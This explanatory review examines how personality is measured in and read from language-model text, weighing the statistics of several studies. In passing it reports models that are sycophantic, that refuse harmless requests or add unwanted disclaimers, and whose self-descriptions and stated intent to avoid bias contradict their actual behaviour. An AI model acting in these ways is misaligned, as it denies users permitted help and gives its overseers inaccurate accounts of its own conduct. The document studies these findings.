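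The LMLPA paper suggests that language may express only four independent dimensions of personality. The split in the conscientiousness questions points to another explanation. Questions about checking facts and planning answers grouped with openness, while those about missing details, illogical answers and losing focus grouped with neuroticism. One component may therefore reflect the model's self-reported ability, and the other its self-reported faults. In models' self-descriptions, Contreras found a similarly broad dimension that resembles the general idea of a good assistant. The models' openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness scores also mostly rose together in the Reddit study.

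In a final test, Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B personality profiles at different levels and checked whether the scores changed to match. They mostly did, but rarely reached the extremes. With the least agreeable profile, most agreeableness scores were around 2 or 3. At the highest assigned level of neuroticism, Llama 3's score fell to about 2, which the researchers attribute to its safeguards. Like the questionnaire results in PersonaLLM, these results show that the test detects an assigned character, but not that it can measure a model's default output.

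### Which words a judge relies on

Harbison and Goel (2026), in *LEX-EC*, hid parts of texts to study what judge models respond to. They used texts by people who had filled in a Big Five questionnaire, and asked five models to label each writer high or low on every trait. They then asked again after replacing most content words with underscores, keeping function words, punctuation, and words about emotions and thinking. An invented sentence such as "I was so happy at the stadium in Denver" would become "I was so happy at the _ in _".

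The table shows how well labels by GPT-5.4 mini matched the questionnaire results for 2,468 student essays from the collection used in PersonaLLM.

| Trait | Correlation, full text | Correlation, masked | Kappa, full text | Kappa, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .168 | .158 | .124 | .145 |
| Conscientiousness | .220 | .121 | .220 | .119 |
| Extraversion | .187 | .147 | .187 | .144 |
| Agreeableness | .151 | .150 | .135 | .136 |
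| Neuroticism | .115 | .083 | .044 | .026 |

All the correlations are weak. The strongest, for conscientiousness, accounts for only about 5% of the variation, and that correlation fell by almost half without the content words. The labels for openness and agreeableness were about as accurate without those words. Emotional and function words can therefore support some trait labels, while others depend more on what the author writes about. The test is limited because a model may use different evidence when it can see the whole text.

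The topic mattered more in 226 short posts in which graduate students introduced themselves to their classmates. Only extraversion showed a link in most combinations of model and prompt, and masking reduced the number from seven out of ten to two. For GPT-4o mini, the correlation dropped from .226 to .062. The students had been asked about their hobbies and interests, so the judges probably relied on descriptions of social activities. Single Facebook statuses, which averaged 17 words, gave almost no usable information. Only four of 50 correlations were significant before masking, and chance alone would produce two or three.

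A judge's explanations are also an unreliable guide to its evidence. Half of GPT-4o mini's explanations for extraversion labels in the student posts cited the post's topic or the student's background. Telling the model to focus on language reduced this to 32%, but the type of explanation did not reliably distinguish correct labels from incorrect ones. With the basic prompt, for example, explanations mentioned sport and fitness equally often for correct and incorrect "high" labels.

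In *PsyTEx* (Bhandarkar, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), each model listed signs of a trait, marked the passages in a text that showed them, and judged the text with and without those passages. On the student essays, six models were right 52% to 57% of the time on average, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 51% to 57% of the time without the marked passages.

Bhandarkar and colleagues suggest that the models make little use of the relevant passages, but GPT-4o's detailed results point to a different problem. The passages clearly influenced its labels, but didn't make them more accurate across the five traits. With the full essays, GPT-4o recognised 71% of highly conscientious authors and 49% of those low in conscientiousness. With the passages removed, it recognised 15% and 93%.

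The judges did even worse on some Dark Triad traits. In a second collection, with texts by more than 1,100 people, the typical error on a 1-to-5 scale was under 0.9 points for openness but between 2.1 and 2.5 points for psychopathy. In one case, ChatGPT treated an apparent expression of gratitude as evidence of narcissism.

### Trained embeddings against direct ratings

Researchers can also train a program on embeddings instead of asking a judge model for a rating. Maharjan, Jin and colleagues compared the two methods in *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* (2025), using 935,102 Reddit posts by 1,568 users with known Big Five scores. They trained a neural network on OpenAI embeddings and asked GPT-4o to rate each post directly.

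The table gives the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. Lower is better.

| Trait | Trained on embeddings | GPT-4o's direct ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 417.9 | 668.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 546.4 | 767.0 |
| Extraversion | 510.4 | 848.4 |
| Agreeableness | 599.5 | 919.5 |
| Neuroticism | 560.3 | 624.6 |
| Average | 526.9 | 765.6 |

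The trained network's error is 31% lower than GPT-4o's, since (765.6 − 526.9) ÷ 765.6 = 0.31. Maharjan and colleagues describe it as 45% lower, but 45% is how much higher GPT-4o's error is than the network's. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 23 points for the network and 28 for GPT-4o on a scale from 0 to 100. Both are large, since guessing 50 for everybody would give an error of 29 points if scores were spread evenly over that scale.

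The comparison may also overstate the trained network's performance. Maharjan and colleagues treated each post as an independent sample, although the average user contributed about 600 posts, all with the same trait scores. They report no split by author, so posts by the same person could appear in both the training and test data. The network could then link a person's favourite subjects to their scores without learning anything general about personality, which GPT-4o had no opportunity to do. It would be fairer to test both methods only on users who are not in the training data.

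### Do self-descriptions match behaviour?

LMLPA assumes that a model's statements about its writing are informative. Questionnaire scores and text can agree closely when a model produces both at once. De Duro, Franchino and Stella (2026), in *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics*, had nine models play people with assigned traits and backgrounds and explain every questionnaire answer in writing. The questionnaires covered life satisfaction and depression, plus anxiety and stress for one model, so the results don't directly concern the Big Five.

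The researchers measured the emotions in the explanations and how the words were connected, then trained a program to predict the questionnaire scores from these features. For Mistral Small, the language alone accounted for 62% of the variation in depression and 69% in anxiety on one of the questionnaires. But each explanation was written to justify a score, so this mostly tests whether the model's explanations were consistent with its scores. The program did much worse on a version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS without its safety training, accounting for at most about 6% of the variation in depression, even when it also used the assigned traits and background.

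Links with behaviour outside the questionnaire are much weaker. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that models' stable self-reported traits do not consistently predict what they do in other tasks. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether better questions would help. They gave 11 models questionnaires and four tasks measuring risk-taking in a card game, sycophancy, honesty about their own confidence, and implicit bias.

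The Big Five scores barely predicted the models' behaviour. Only three of 88 correlations were significant, fewer than chance would produce on average, and two of those were in the wrong direction. Broad traits rarely correlate above .20 with specific behaviour in people either, so this is only partly a failure of the models. Answers to questions about the task itself, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully, predicted behaviour better, with an average correlation of .40 when implicit bias is left out.

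That figure comes from conversations in which the model could still see its questionnaire answers. When Kocielnik and colleagues moved the task to a separate conversation, the link largely disappeared for most models, and it weakened most for sycophancy. The earlier answers had probably influenced the model as part of the prompt. The link for implicit bias persisted across conversations, but it was reversed. The more strongly a model stated its intention to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its responses were.

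Contreras addressed the objection that questionnaires written for humans contain the wrong questions for models. He wrote 300 items about behaviour typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. The answers from 25 models grouped into five dimensions. Each model also responded five times to each of 20 ordinary user requests, which produced 2,500 texts. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each judged the texts that did not come from their own developer's models, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 texts.

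The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

| Dimension | Self-description and people | Self-description and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

The models' descriptions of themselves were almost unrelated to people's ratings, although Cronbach's alpha was at least .93 on every dimension. The mismatch was clearest for guardedness, where people and judges largely agreed on which models were cautious but the models' own answers did not reflect this. The match was better for verbosity, although with only 25 models even a correlation of .40 is uncertain. Self-described verbosity was also nearly unrelated to the number of words the models wrote, with a correlation of .12. This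 is a problem for LMLPA, whose first question asks to what extent the model produces lengthy responses.

### When the writer and the judge share a stereotype

A judge model may agree with a writer model because both learned the same stereotypes from similar text. If the writer describes itself as a typical extravert and the judge scores answers against the same stereotype, the scores will be consistent even if the writer's ordinary output shows no extraversion. The risk is greatest in LMLPA, where GPT-4-Turbo both wrote and scored the answers. In PersonaLLM, GPT-4 similarly gave high ratings to stories written by GPT-4.

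The responsiveness results in Contreras's table are what would be expected if this objection were right. Self-descriptions correlated .53 with the judges' ratings but only .18 with people's ratings. Judges did not rate their own developers' models, so favouring those models can't explain the gap. Differences in length, formatting and exclamation marks don't explain it either. Using several judges would not remove a bias that they all share. But the gap is only just significant (p = .04), with no correction for multiple tests, so Contreras treats it as suggestive.

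The best reply to the objection is to check judges against people who read the same texts, or against writers whose traits are known. The first check gives judges reasonable support, since their ratings had an average correlation of .51 with people's, which is substantial, especially because people's ratings were themselves noisy. But agreement was weak for deference, and judges' verbosity ratings followed word count much more closely than people's did (.87 compared with .44). Human readers may also share the judges' stereotypes.

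Testing the judges on text by people whose self-rated traits are known is a stricter check, and their accuracy on the student essays was close to chance. This doesn't prove that the judges only recognise stereotypes, because people's self-rated traits leave few traces in their writing.

De Duro and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they applied their program, trained only on text that Mistral Small wrote in assigned roles, to transcripts of 63 people with clinical depression and 52 without. Using one of the depression questionnaires, the program scored a randomly chosen person with depression higher than a randomly chosen person without it 78% of the time. When they used the scores to sort people into the two groups, 68% of the labels were correct, compared with 55% for labelling everyone as depressed. At least some of what the model wrote about depression therefore matched how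 depressed people speak, but we can't assume the same for a Big Five trait without testing it.

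## Life stories written from real people's profiles

Judge models did badly at reading traits from people's essays, but they may do much better with text that a model writes from a detailed description. Wigler, Tsfasman and Hrkalovic tested this in *Stories of Your Life as Others* (April 2026). They started from the questionnaire answers of 290 real people, rather than the five either-or labels that PersonaLLM gave its characters. One model turned each person's answers into a description, a second wrote a life story from it, and a third scored the person's traits from the story without seeing the description or the answers. The researchers then compared these scores with those from the questionnaire.

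### From answers to story and back

The participants came from an earlier study of how people choose partners for joint tasks. Each had filled in the HEXACO-60, which has ten items for each of the six HEXACO traits, and nine short scales on trust, social anxiety and psychopathic traits. Claude Opus 4.6 received each person's 60 answers, their other scores, a brief note on their appearance, and biographical facts from transcripts of their conversations. It then wrote a life story of about 1,000 words, addressed to "you", with examples of how such a person behaves.

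OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then answered a life story interview as that person. Psychologists use this format to ask about the chapters, key scenes and hopes of someone's life. The 24 answers came to about 8,000 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read them and rated the narrator on the same 60 items.

Scores from the stories correlated with the participants' own scores at .750 on average, ranging from .682 for conscientiousness to .825 for extraversion. Correlations for the nine other scales ranged from .314 to .645. When Sonnet scored stories by Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, the average correlations were almost as high, at .744 and .740. Across all ten writer models and three scorers, Hermes 4 405B was the weakest writer, with an average of .638, and Sonnet was the second weakest, at .649, although it was the strongest scorer.

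### What to compare .750 with

Wigler and colleagues compare their result of .750 with how consistently people answer the same questionnaire twice. For *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*, Henry, Thielmann and colleagues (2022) tested 416 people twice, 13 days apart. The median correlation between the two occasions was .88 for the 100-item version and .86 for the 60-item version. Wigler and colleagues use the .88 figure, which puts their result at 85% of the human one. Their own participants filled in the 60-item version, and using its figure would give 87%.

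The correlation for a round trip can be higher than the human figure, which the paper calls a "ceiling", because Opus had the participants' answers in front of it, while people who retake a questionnaire don't have their first answers. A perfect round trip would give a correlation of 1. When Sonnet scored the 1,000-word descriptions directly, the correlation was .882, so the descriptions preserved about 78% of the variation in the participants' scores, and the stories preserved 56%.

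The table adds some other comparisons.

| What the participants' or writers' own trait scores are compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Their answers 13 days later, 60-item version | .86 |
| A judge's scores for the description | .88 |
| A judge's scores for the generated life story | .75 |
| Ratings by someone who knows them | .46 to .61 |
| A trained model's scores for real life story interviews | about .40 |
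| The participants' short real conversations | .05 to .42 |

The ratings by acquaintances come from an earlier study that Henry and colleagues cite, in which Joshua Oltmanns and colleagues trained a model on interviews with 1,409 people. Those real interviews are the closest human counterpart to the generated stories. Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, reached a similar .42 with people's stream-of-thought writing and no special training.

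These studies used different questionnaires and methods, so the gaps are only approximate. Still, the generated stories show traits much more plainly than people's own words do. This is expected, because the description told the model which traits to show, while people telling their life story are thinking about other things. The stories may also exaggerate. Three models rated both the stories and the descriptions for features such as warmth, and for 54 of 90 feature-trait pairs, the link was stronger in the stories than in the descriptions.

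### Controls for biography and memorised items

A story might be traceable to a person through a job or a home town instead of personality. To check this, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash remove all biographical details from the descriptions. Models then read a story and picked the matching description from five. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 79.4% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 79.0%, compared with 20% for random guessing. Gemini was right 95.2% of the time, but it had also removed the details from the descriptions.

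This masked matching shows that biography isn't the only link between a story and its source, but it doesn't rule out copied wording. GPT-4.1 had read the original description, so if that mentioned someone who rehearses phone calls, the habit could appear in both texts and reveal the match. The matching also doesn't show how Sonnet reached its scores, because the stories still contained the narrator's biography when Sonnet read them. Removing the biography before scoring would test this more directly.

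The researchers also checked whether the stories repeated questionnaire items. They compared every sentence with every item using Jaccard similarity:

similarity = words in both sentences ÷ distinct words in either sentence

No sentence in about 2.3 million words exceeded the threshold of 0.7 for similarity to an item. This rules out near-verbatim copying, but a paraphrase would easily fall below the threshold. For example, the invented item "I rarely feel nervous before a big event" and the sentence "Big events hardly ever make me nervous" share two of 13 distinct words, a similarity of 0.15. On average, 7.9 self-descriptions per story shared a theme with the items.

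A model might also have seen the participants' data during training, so the researchers had OLMo score the stories. OLMo's training text is public and doesn't include the dataset. The correlation fell to .611 but stayed far above zero, so recovery doesn't depend on a scorer that has memorised the participants' answers.

### The stories and the participants' conversations

For 248 participants, the researchers could compare the stories with at least three real conversations of about three minutes each. Models rated both on ten features. The correlations between the story and conversation ratings ranged from .084 for humour to .268 for vulnerability, so the strongest accounts for only about 7% of the variation. The paper reports nine of the ten correlations as significant at a corrected threshold of .005, but only five have p-values that meet it: vulnerability, agency, emotional valence (how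 positive or negative the text is), dominance and emotional intensity.

Even these links may not come from personality alone. Opus took its biographical facts from transcripts of the participants' conversations. If a participant had talked about an illness, it could also appear in the generated story and make both texts sound vulnerable.

The models reproduced very little of the variety in how people form sentences. Average sentence length varied across participants by 107% of its mean in the conversations and by only 7.5% in the stories. Part of this gap comes from comparing short bits of speech with long written answers, but sentence length in the stories was also almost unrelated to any trait. GPT-4.1 expressed personality through what the narrators did and felt. The study has no life stories written by the participants, so it can't show how closely the generated ones resemble what these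 people would have written.

### Training on essays instead

Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*. They trained five models on the student essays that PersonaLLM used for comparison, with each essay labelled high or low on every Big Five trait. The models were Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, all small or old by 2026.

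In the basic method, the researchers trained a model to write a student's essay from the student's five trait labels. They trained other versions to prefer an essay that matched the labels over one that didn't. They then assigned each model all 32 combinations of high and low traits and gave it a Big Five questionnaire for each one. A profile counted as matched only if all five trait scores fell on the correct side of the midpoint.

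Random guessing would match one profile in 32 on average. The 26 trained versions in the main comparison averaged 1.2 matches, and the five untrained models averaged 1.4. The untrained Gemma 7B had the highest count, with 3. In a further test, versions of Llama 3.1 8B without safety restrictions also reached 3, with and without training on the essays.

Three matches are not strong evidence of success. If each profile has a 1 in 32 chance of matching, the probability of exactly k matches is

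P(k) = C(32, k) × (1/32)^k × (31/32)^(32 − k)

where C(32, k) is the number of ways to choose k profiles from 32. This gives 36.2% for no matches, 37.4% for one and 18.7% for two, which leaves about 8% for three or more. The paper lists 55 results, including those for the unrestricted models, so chance alone would produce about four with at least three matches. There were six, five of them from the same unrestricted Llama model.

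Training reduced the variance of the questionnaire answers by roughly 15% to 33%. Rajput and colleagues interpret this as a gain in reliability. But they calculated the variance across the 32 assigned personalities, so the drop could also mean that the trained models responded less to their assigned personality.

### Single traits and whole profiles

Rajput and colleagues argue that earlier studies overstated their success by scoring one trait at a time. The arithmetic supports them, since a model that gets each trait right with probability p gets all five right with probability p⁵ if errors on different traits are independent.

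| Correct on each trait | Correct on all five | Expected matches out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 1.0 |
| 60% | 7.8% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 16.8% | 5.4 |
| 80% | 32.8% | 10.5 |
| 90% | 59.0% | 18.9 |

The gap can be even wider if errors are not independent. A model that always got four traits right and one wrong would score 80% on single traits but never match a full profile. The paper gives two examples with one wrong trait. In one, a student describes a great night out and wants "to have some fun". The model labelled the writer an extravert and got the other four traits right, but the student had scored as an introvert on the questionnaire.

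The same table shows a limitation of the study. A model with 60% accuracy on each trait would match only two or three profiles in 32 attempts, which is hard to distinguish from luck. The low counts therefore don't prove that models have special difficulty combining traits, since weak performance on each trait would be enough to explain them.

The .750 in the life-story study is also an average over single traits. If scores follow a bell curve and the researchers split each trait at its median, the share of people on the correct side is

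1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

With the angle in radians, r = .750 gives 77% for each trait. If errors are independent, all six HEXACO traits would be right for about 21% of participants (0.77⁶), or roughly 60 of the 290, compared with 1.6% by chance. At least one trait would still be wrong for most stories. The masked matching is more direct evidence about whole profiles, because the matchers saw the full personality description.

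### Why the results do not conflict

GPT-4.1 was given an explicit description of each person, while the models in the essay study had to learn from examples how an open or conscientious student writes. The essays are poor training data for this. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025) report in *Mind Reading or Misreading?* that earlier systems typically reached 55% to 65% accuracy per trait on these essays. When they tested five models themselves, the best result that was reasonably balanced between high and low scorers was GPT-4's 59% for agreeableness. If essays by open and less open students are this similar, training on them mostly teaches a model how students write in general.

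The two studies also tested different skills. Wigler and colleagues scored what the models wrote, while Rajput and colleagues trained models to write essays and then scored their questionnaire answers. Some versions had questionnaire answers in their training prompts, but they were still trained to write essays. Nobody rated the essays that the trained models wrote, so some may have expressed the assigned traits.

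Cho and colleagues trained small models on conversations and Reddit comments, and also trained them to give questionnaire answers that fit a numerical profile. On two questionnaires the models had not seen, their typical error was 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 29 for always choosing the midpoint. Judge models were also asked which of two Llama-3-8B speakers had more of a trait. Their accuracy fell from 75.3% to 51.3% when the speakers had not had the questionnaire training, where guessing gives 50%. Small models can therefore express a full profile, but in this experiment they did not learn to do so from text alone.

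But the weak essays can't fully explain the low counts, because the questionnaire prompts also named the target traits, telling the model to answer as if it were, for example, "positive in openness". In PersonaLLM, GPT-3.5 followed similar labels well. With that study's effect sizes and a cut-off halfway between the high and low groups, it would match about 19 of 32 profiles, while Rajput and colleagues' untrained GPT-3.5 matched one. The prompts' unusual wording ("positive in neuroticism") or the scale, on which 1 meant "very much like me", may have confused the models, but the paper doesn't test either possibility.

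### Stories without a profile

Wigler and colleagues also asked three of the models to write a life story without giving them a personality, and had the same models fill in the HEXACO-60 about themselves. The table gives the scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, for the two models with complete results.

| Trait | People | Gemini, questionnaire | Gemini, story | Grok, questionnaire | Grok, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
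| Honesty-humility | 3.43 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Emotionality | 3.29 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Extraversion | 3.23 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Agreeableness | 3.29 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.69 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| Openness | 3.69 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Without a profile, both models wrote about people who were more honest, more outgoing and less emotional than average. The request for a life story still affected the scores, most clearly for emotionality, which was at least a point higher in the stories than in the questionnaires. Sonnet's scoring habits may also have affected them.

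The recovery correlation does not measure this default because, as with the rewritten abstracts, adding the same amount to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. Stories written from the 290 profiles also varied about three to six times as much as stories generated repeatedly without a profile. The correlation of .750 therefore shows that a model can express a profile it is given, but is little evidence of the traits in its writing without one.

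## Workplace texts in English and Hindi, scored by closeness to gender stereotypes

Giving a model a personality may also change how closely its writing follows gender stereotypes. Kumar, Gautam and colleagues tested this with 23,400 short workplace texts that models wrote as fictional workers in India (*Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, 2026). They scored each text on its stereotyped content, so a text by a female persona could still score as male-stereotyped. They conclude that assigned traits shift this score, in some cases by more than the persona's gender does. Many of the numbers appear only in the master's thesis behind the paper, *The Persona Effect* by Kumar and Gautam.

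### The prompts and the texts

Each prompt gave the model a persona with a gender, an occupation and a personality, and called for a document someone in that job might write, such as a lesson plan or a repair checklist. The document had to be six to eight sentences long and reflect the persona's "thoughts, emotions, and worldview". Half of the 50 occupations are stereotypically male in India, such as plumber, and half are stereotypically female, such as midwife.

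The personality was a high or low level of one of nine traits, the six from HEXACO and the three from the Dark Triad. Each level had its own description. A highly open persona, for example, "deeply appreciates artistic beauty and nature". The researchers also requested baseline texts without a personality from male, female and gender-neutral personas. With 18 personalities and two languages, each model wrote

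(2 genders × 18 personalities + 3 baselines) × 50 occupations × 2 languages = 3,900 texts

The six models were GPT-5 nano, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1, Mixtral 8x7B, Gemma 3 1B and Falcon Mamba 7B, all well behind the leading models of late 2026.

To check the Dark Triad descriptions, the researchers had a GPT-5 model answer a 27-item questionnaire in character. It scored 44 out of 45 for Machiavellianism with the high description and 12 with the low one. As in PersonaLLM, questionnaire scores are weak evidence that the trait appears in the writing. One printed example is meant to show high narcissism, but its narrator is a police officer with trembling hands who wishes someone would tell her she is doing okay.

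Other examples show why the researchers expected gender and personality to interact. Llama wrote task lists for a female and a male domestic worker, both high in psychopathy. The woman plans to sell her employer's cooking oil, shrink the family's clothes and put extra spice in their food to upset their stomachs. The man orders biryani at the household's expense and eats it off the good china. Kumar and colleagues think this reflects a stereotype that women's aggression is hidden and men's is open. However, they chose the pair themselves, and a single pair could differ by chance.

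### From word tests to a score for a whole text

The score comes from a line of tests that began with Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. Their Word Embedding Association Test adapts a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair words. In one version, it takes a set of male words and a set of female words and computes how much closer each word is to career words than to family words:

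association(word) = average cosine with career words − average cosine with family words

The result is the male words' average association minus the female words' average, divided by the standard deviation of the associations across all the words. Caliskan and colleagues reproduced a range of known human biases using embeddings trained on web text.

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019) extended the test to sentences by putting each word in a template that adds little meaning. *IndiBias* (2024), which applies the method to Indian stereotypes, gives "This is a [caring]" and "[Anjali] is here" as examples.

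Kumar and colleagues compiled lists of words stereotypically linked to men and to women, put them into similar templates and converted the sentences into embeddings with IndicSBERT, a program trained on Indian languages. They then averaged the roughly 1,000 male-stereotyped embeddings, position by position, and did the same for the roughly 1,100 female-stereotyped ones. The score of a new sentence is

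score(sentence) = cos(sentence, male average) − cos(sentence, female average)

A positive score means the sentence is closer to the male average. For a whole text, Kumar and colleagues kept only the sentence score furthest from zero, reasoning that the most stereotyped sentence makes the strongest impression on a reader.

This choice can reverse the result. Suppose that a nurse's report has three sentences with these invented similarities:

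| Sentence | Male average | Female average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I sat with the frightened patients. | 0.38 | 0.42 | −0.04 |
| I helped a new mother wash her baby. | 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| I ordered the porters to clear the corridor. | 0.44 | 0.38 | +0.06 |

The average is (−0.04 − 0.05 + 0.06) ÷ 3 = −0.01, which is slightly female. The score furthest from zero is +0.06, so the whole text counts as male-stereotyped.

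In the real data, the extreme sentence and the average fell on the same side of zero in 87.2% of texts, so the scores of about one text in eight, or roughly 3,000 texts, would change sign. With the median sentence, agreement drops to 77.4%. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the choice doesn't drive their results, but they report only how often the signs agreed, not whether the trait effects stayed the same.

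A small change in one sentence's score can also make the extreme score jump. If the nurse's order to the porters had scored +0.04 instead of +0.06, the score for the whole text would have fallen from +0.06 to −0.05. That drop of 0.11 is five times the largest trait effect in the study. An average over all the sentences would have fallen by less than 0.01.

### The male lean and the position of zero

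Kumar and colleagues report that all six models leaned towards the male side even without an assigned personality. Their table doesn't support this for two of the models. Only 32.7% of Gemma's English baseline texts scored above zero, as did 39.3% of Falcon Mamba's English texts and 46.0% of its Hindi ones. In the other nine combinations of model and language, the share was between 54% and 77%. Assigning a personality raised the share in all twelve combinations, from 0.4 percentage points for Mixtral in English to 21.4 for Gemma in English.

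The figures for GPT-5 nano are unreliable. In the paper, the share of its English texts that lean male rises from 57.3% to 64.9% when the prompt adds a personality, but in the thesis it rises from 52% to 76.6%. The thesis's percentage, median and standard deviation for English texts with a personality are identical to the paper's for Hindi texts without one, so at least one of the tables probably has mislabelled rows.

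All these percentages depend on where zero lies, and zero on this scale is not neutral. The word test compares two sets of words, so anything that brings both sets closer to the career words cancels out. Kumar and colleagues' score has no second set, so a similar shift would not cancel out. If workplace prose of any kind is slightly closer to the male average, because of the words on the list or how the embedding program arranges its space, every text will lean male.

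Even the way of averaging matters. The sentence test, as *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* (2022) writes it out, averages a sentence's cosines with the individual sentences in each set. Kumar and colleagues average the embeddings first and then take one cosine. If every embedding has length 1, the two are related by

average of the cosines = length of the average × cosine with the average

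The more varied a set of sentences is, the shorter its average vector. Suppose the male average has length 0.70, the female average has length 0.75, and a text's cosines with them are 0.60 and 0.59. Kumar and colleagues' method gives the text a score of +0.01, but averaging its cosines with the individual sentences gives 0.60 × 0.70 − 0.59 × 0.75 ≈ −0.02. The median score for most of the models was only about 0.02, so a shift of this size would change the sign of many texts' scores.

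The older tests have related problems. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) warns that an effect found with the word test may be an artefact of how embeddings are distributed, and *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof that the test systematically overestimates bias. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* finds that results for sentences may not hold beyond the particular words and templates tested, and suggests that cosine similarity may be a poor measure for sentence embeddings.

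Kumar and colleagues also tried a second embedding program, LaBSE, and chose IndicSBERT partly because it separated male-leaning from female-leaning texts more clearly. This is a reasonable way to find a sensitive program, but it also favours programs that produce larger effects. Reporting results from both would have shown how much the findings depend on the choice.

### Regression results

Differences between texts on the same scale don't depend on where zero lies. Kumar and colleagues estimated these differences with linear regression. Each trait's coefficient is the average difference between its scores and those of texts without a personality, holding language, model and type of occupation constant. The table gives the coefficients printed in the thesis. The last column gives a rough Cohen's d, which is the coefficient divided by 0.038, the average standard deviation of the scores within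 one model and language.

| Trait or gender | Coefficient | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | +0.022 | 0.58 |
| Psychopathy | +0.020 | 0.53 |
| Agreeableness | +0.017 | 0.45 |
| Honesty-humility | +0.015 | 0.39 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.012 | 0.32 |
| Male persona | +0.011 | 0.29 |
| Female persona | −0.005 | −0.13 |

Openness and emotionality had negative coefficients, and narcissism and extraversion had no reliable effect. The effects are moderate at most, and according to the thesis, the scores overlap substantially between conditions.

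The claim that personality can matter more than gender is based on comparing these coefficients. But the gender coefficients compare male and female personas with neutral ones, which were never given a personality. The gap between male and female personas, 0.011 + 0.005 = 0.016, is a fairer measure of the effect of gender. It is smaller than the coefficients for Machiavellianism and psychopathy, about the same as the one for agreeableness and slightly larger than the one for honesty-humility.

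The thesis also describes subtracting the baseline for the same gender and occupation from each score before running the regression. The subtraction would remove much of the gender effect and make the traits look stronger by comparison. The paper describes a regression on the unadjusted scores, so it is unclear which version produced the coefficients.

### High and low levels under one coefficient

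The paper and the thesis each contradict themselves about agreeableness and honesty-humility. The paper's main results report that both traits shift scores towards the male side, but a later passage says that prosocial traits weaken the male lean. The thesis abstract describes a "robust attenuating effect" for both traits, but the results section gives them the positive coefficients in the table.

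Part of the explanation is that the regression has only one coefficient per trait. It pools the texts by agreeable and disagreeable personas, so +0.017 means that these texts together scored higher on average than texts without a personality. The coefficient doesn't show which level of the trait raised the score.

An appendix to the paper gives separate scores for the two levels, but only for male personas. The table below shows these scores averaged across the six models and multiplied by 1,000 for readability.

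| Trait | English, high | English, low | Hindi, high | Hindi, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 18.7 | 22.2 | 16.7 | 12.5 |
| Psychopathy | 14.7 | 21.5 | 11.0 | 10.2 |
| Narcissism | 2.2 | 3.8 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Agreeableness | 6.7 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 16.3 |
| Honesty-humility | 14.3 | 14.5 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| Conscientiousness | 22.2 | −7.3 | 6.7 | −3.8 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −8.2 | −2.7 | −11.2 |
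| Emotionality | −7.5 | 1.2 | −10.8 | −4.7 |
| Openness | −21.7 | 9.8 | −19.8 | −3.0 |

Each average rests on about 300 texts, so a difference between high and low of less than about 6 could easily be chance.

Both accounts are partly right about agreeableness. Agreeable personas scored less male than disagreeable ones, but still above zero. The level of honesty-humility made no difference to the score.

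The table undermines the paper's main conclusion, that Dark Triad traits strengthen male stereotypes. In English, men who were open and straightforward (low Machiavellianism) scored at least as male as manipulative ones, and self-controlled men scored more male than psychopathic ones. Female personas show a similar pattern in at least Llama's English texts, where low psychopathy scored 0.037 and low Machiavellianism 0.030. The large coefficients for these two traits therefore can't come from manipulation or callousness alone. According to the thesis's summary, high levels of the Dark Triad traits had consistently larger effects than low levels, but the English results for male personas show the opposite.

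One possible explanation is that all these descriptions are about how someone treats other people, so the texts focus on conduct instead of the task. Another is that the description of low Machiavellianism mentions manipulation, as something the persona avoids. Gjurković showed that embeddings can miss negation, so "I never deceive a customer" may score much like "I deceive customers".

The level of a trait mattered most for openness and conscientiousness. In English, the score gap between high and low levels was 0.032 for openness and 0.030 for conscientiousness, about twice the gap between male and female personas. These two traits, both outside the Dark Triad, provide the evidence that personality can affect this score more than gender does.

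### English and Hindi

Trait effects were generally smaller in Hindi. Kumar and Gautam report coefficients of 0.022 in English and 0.018 in Hindi for Machiavellianism, and 0.021 and 0.020 for psychopathy. The largest drop they report was for conscientiousness, from 0.010 to 0.001. That English coefficient is small only because high and low conscientiousness had opposite effects.

Kumar and Gautam offer two explanations. Hindi verbs and adjectives carry masculine or feminine endings, which may keep a text's stereotype score about the same whatever personality the text expresses. English training data may also contain more stories that link dominance with men.

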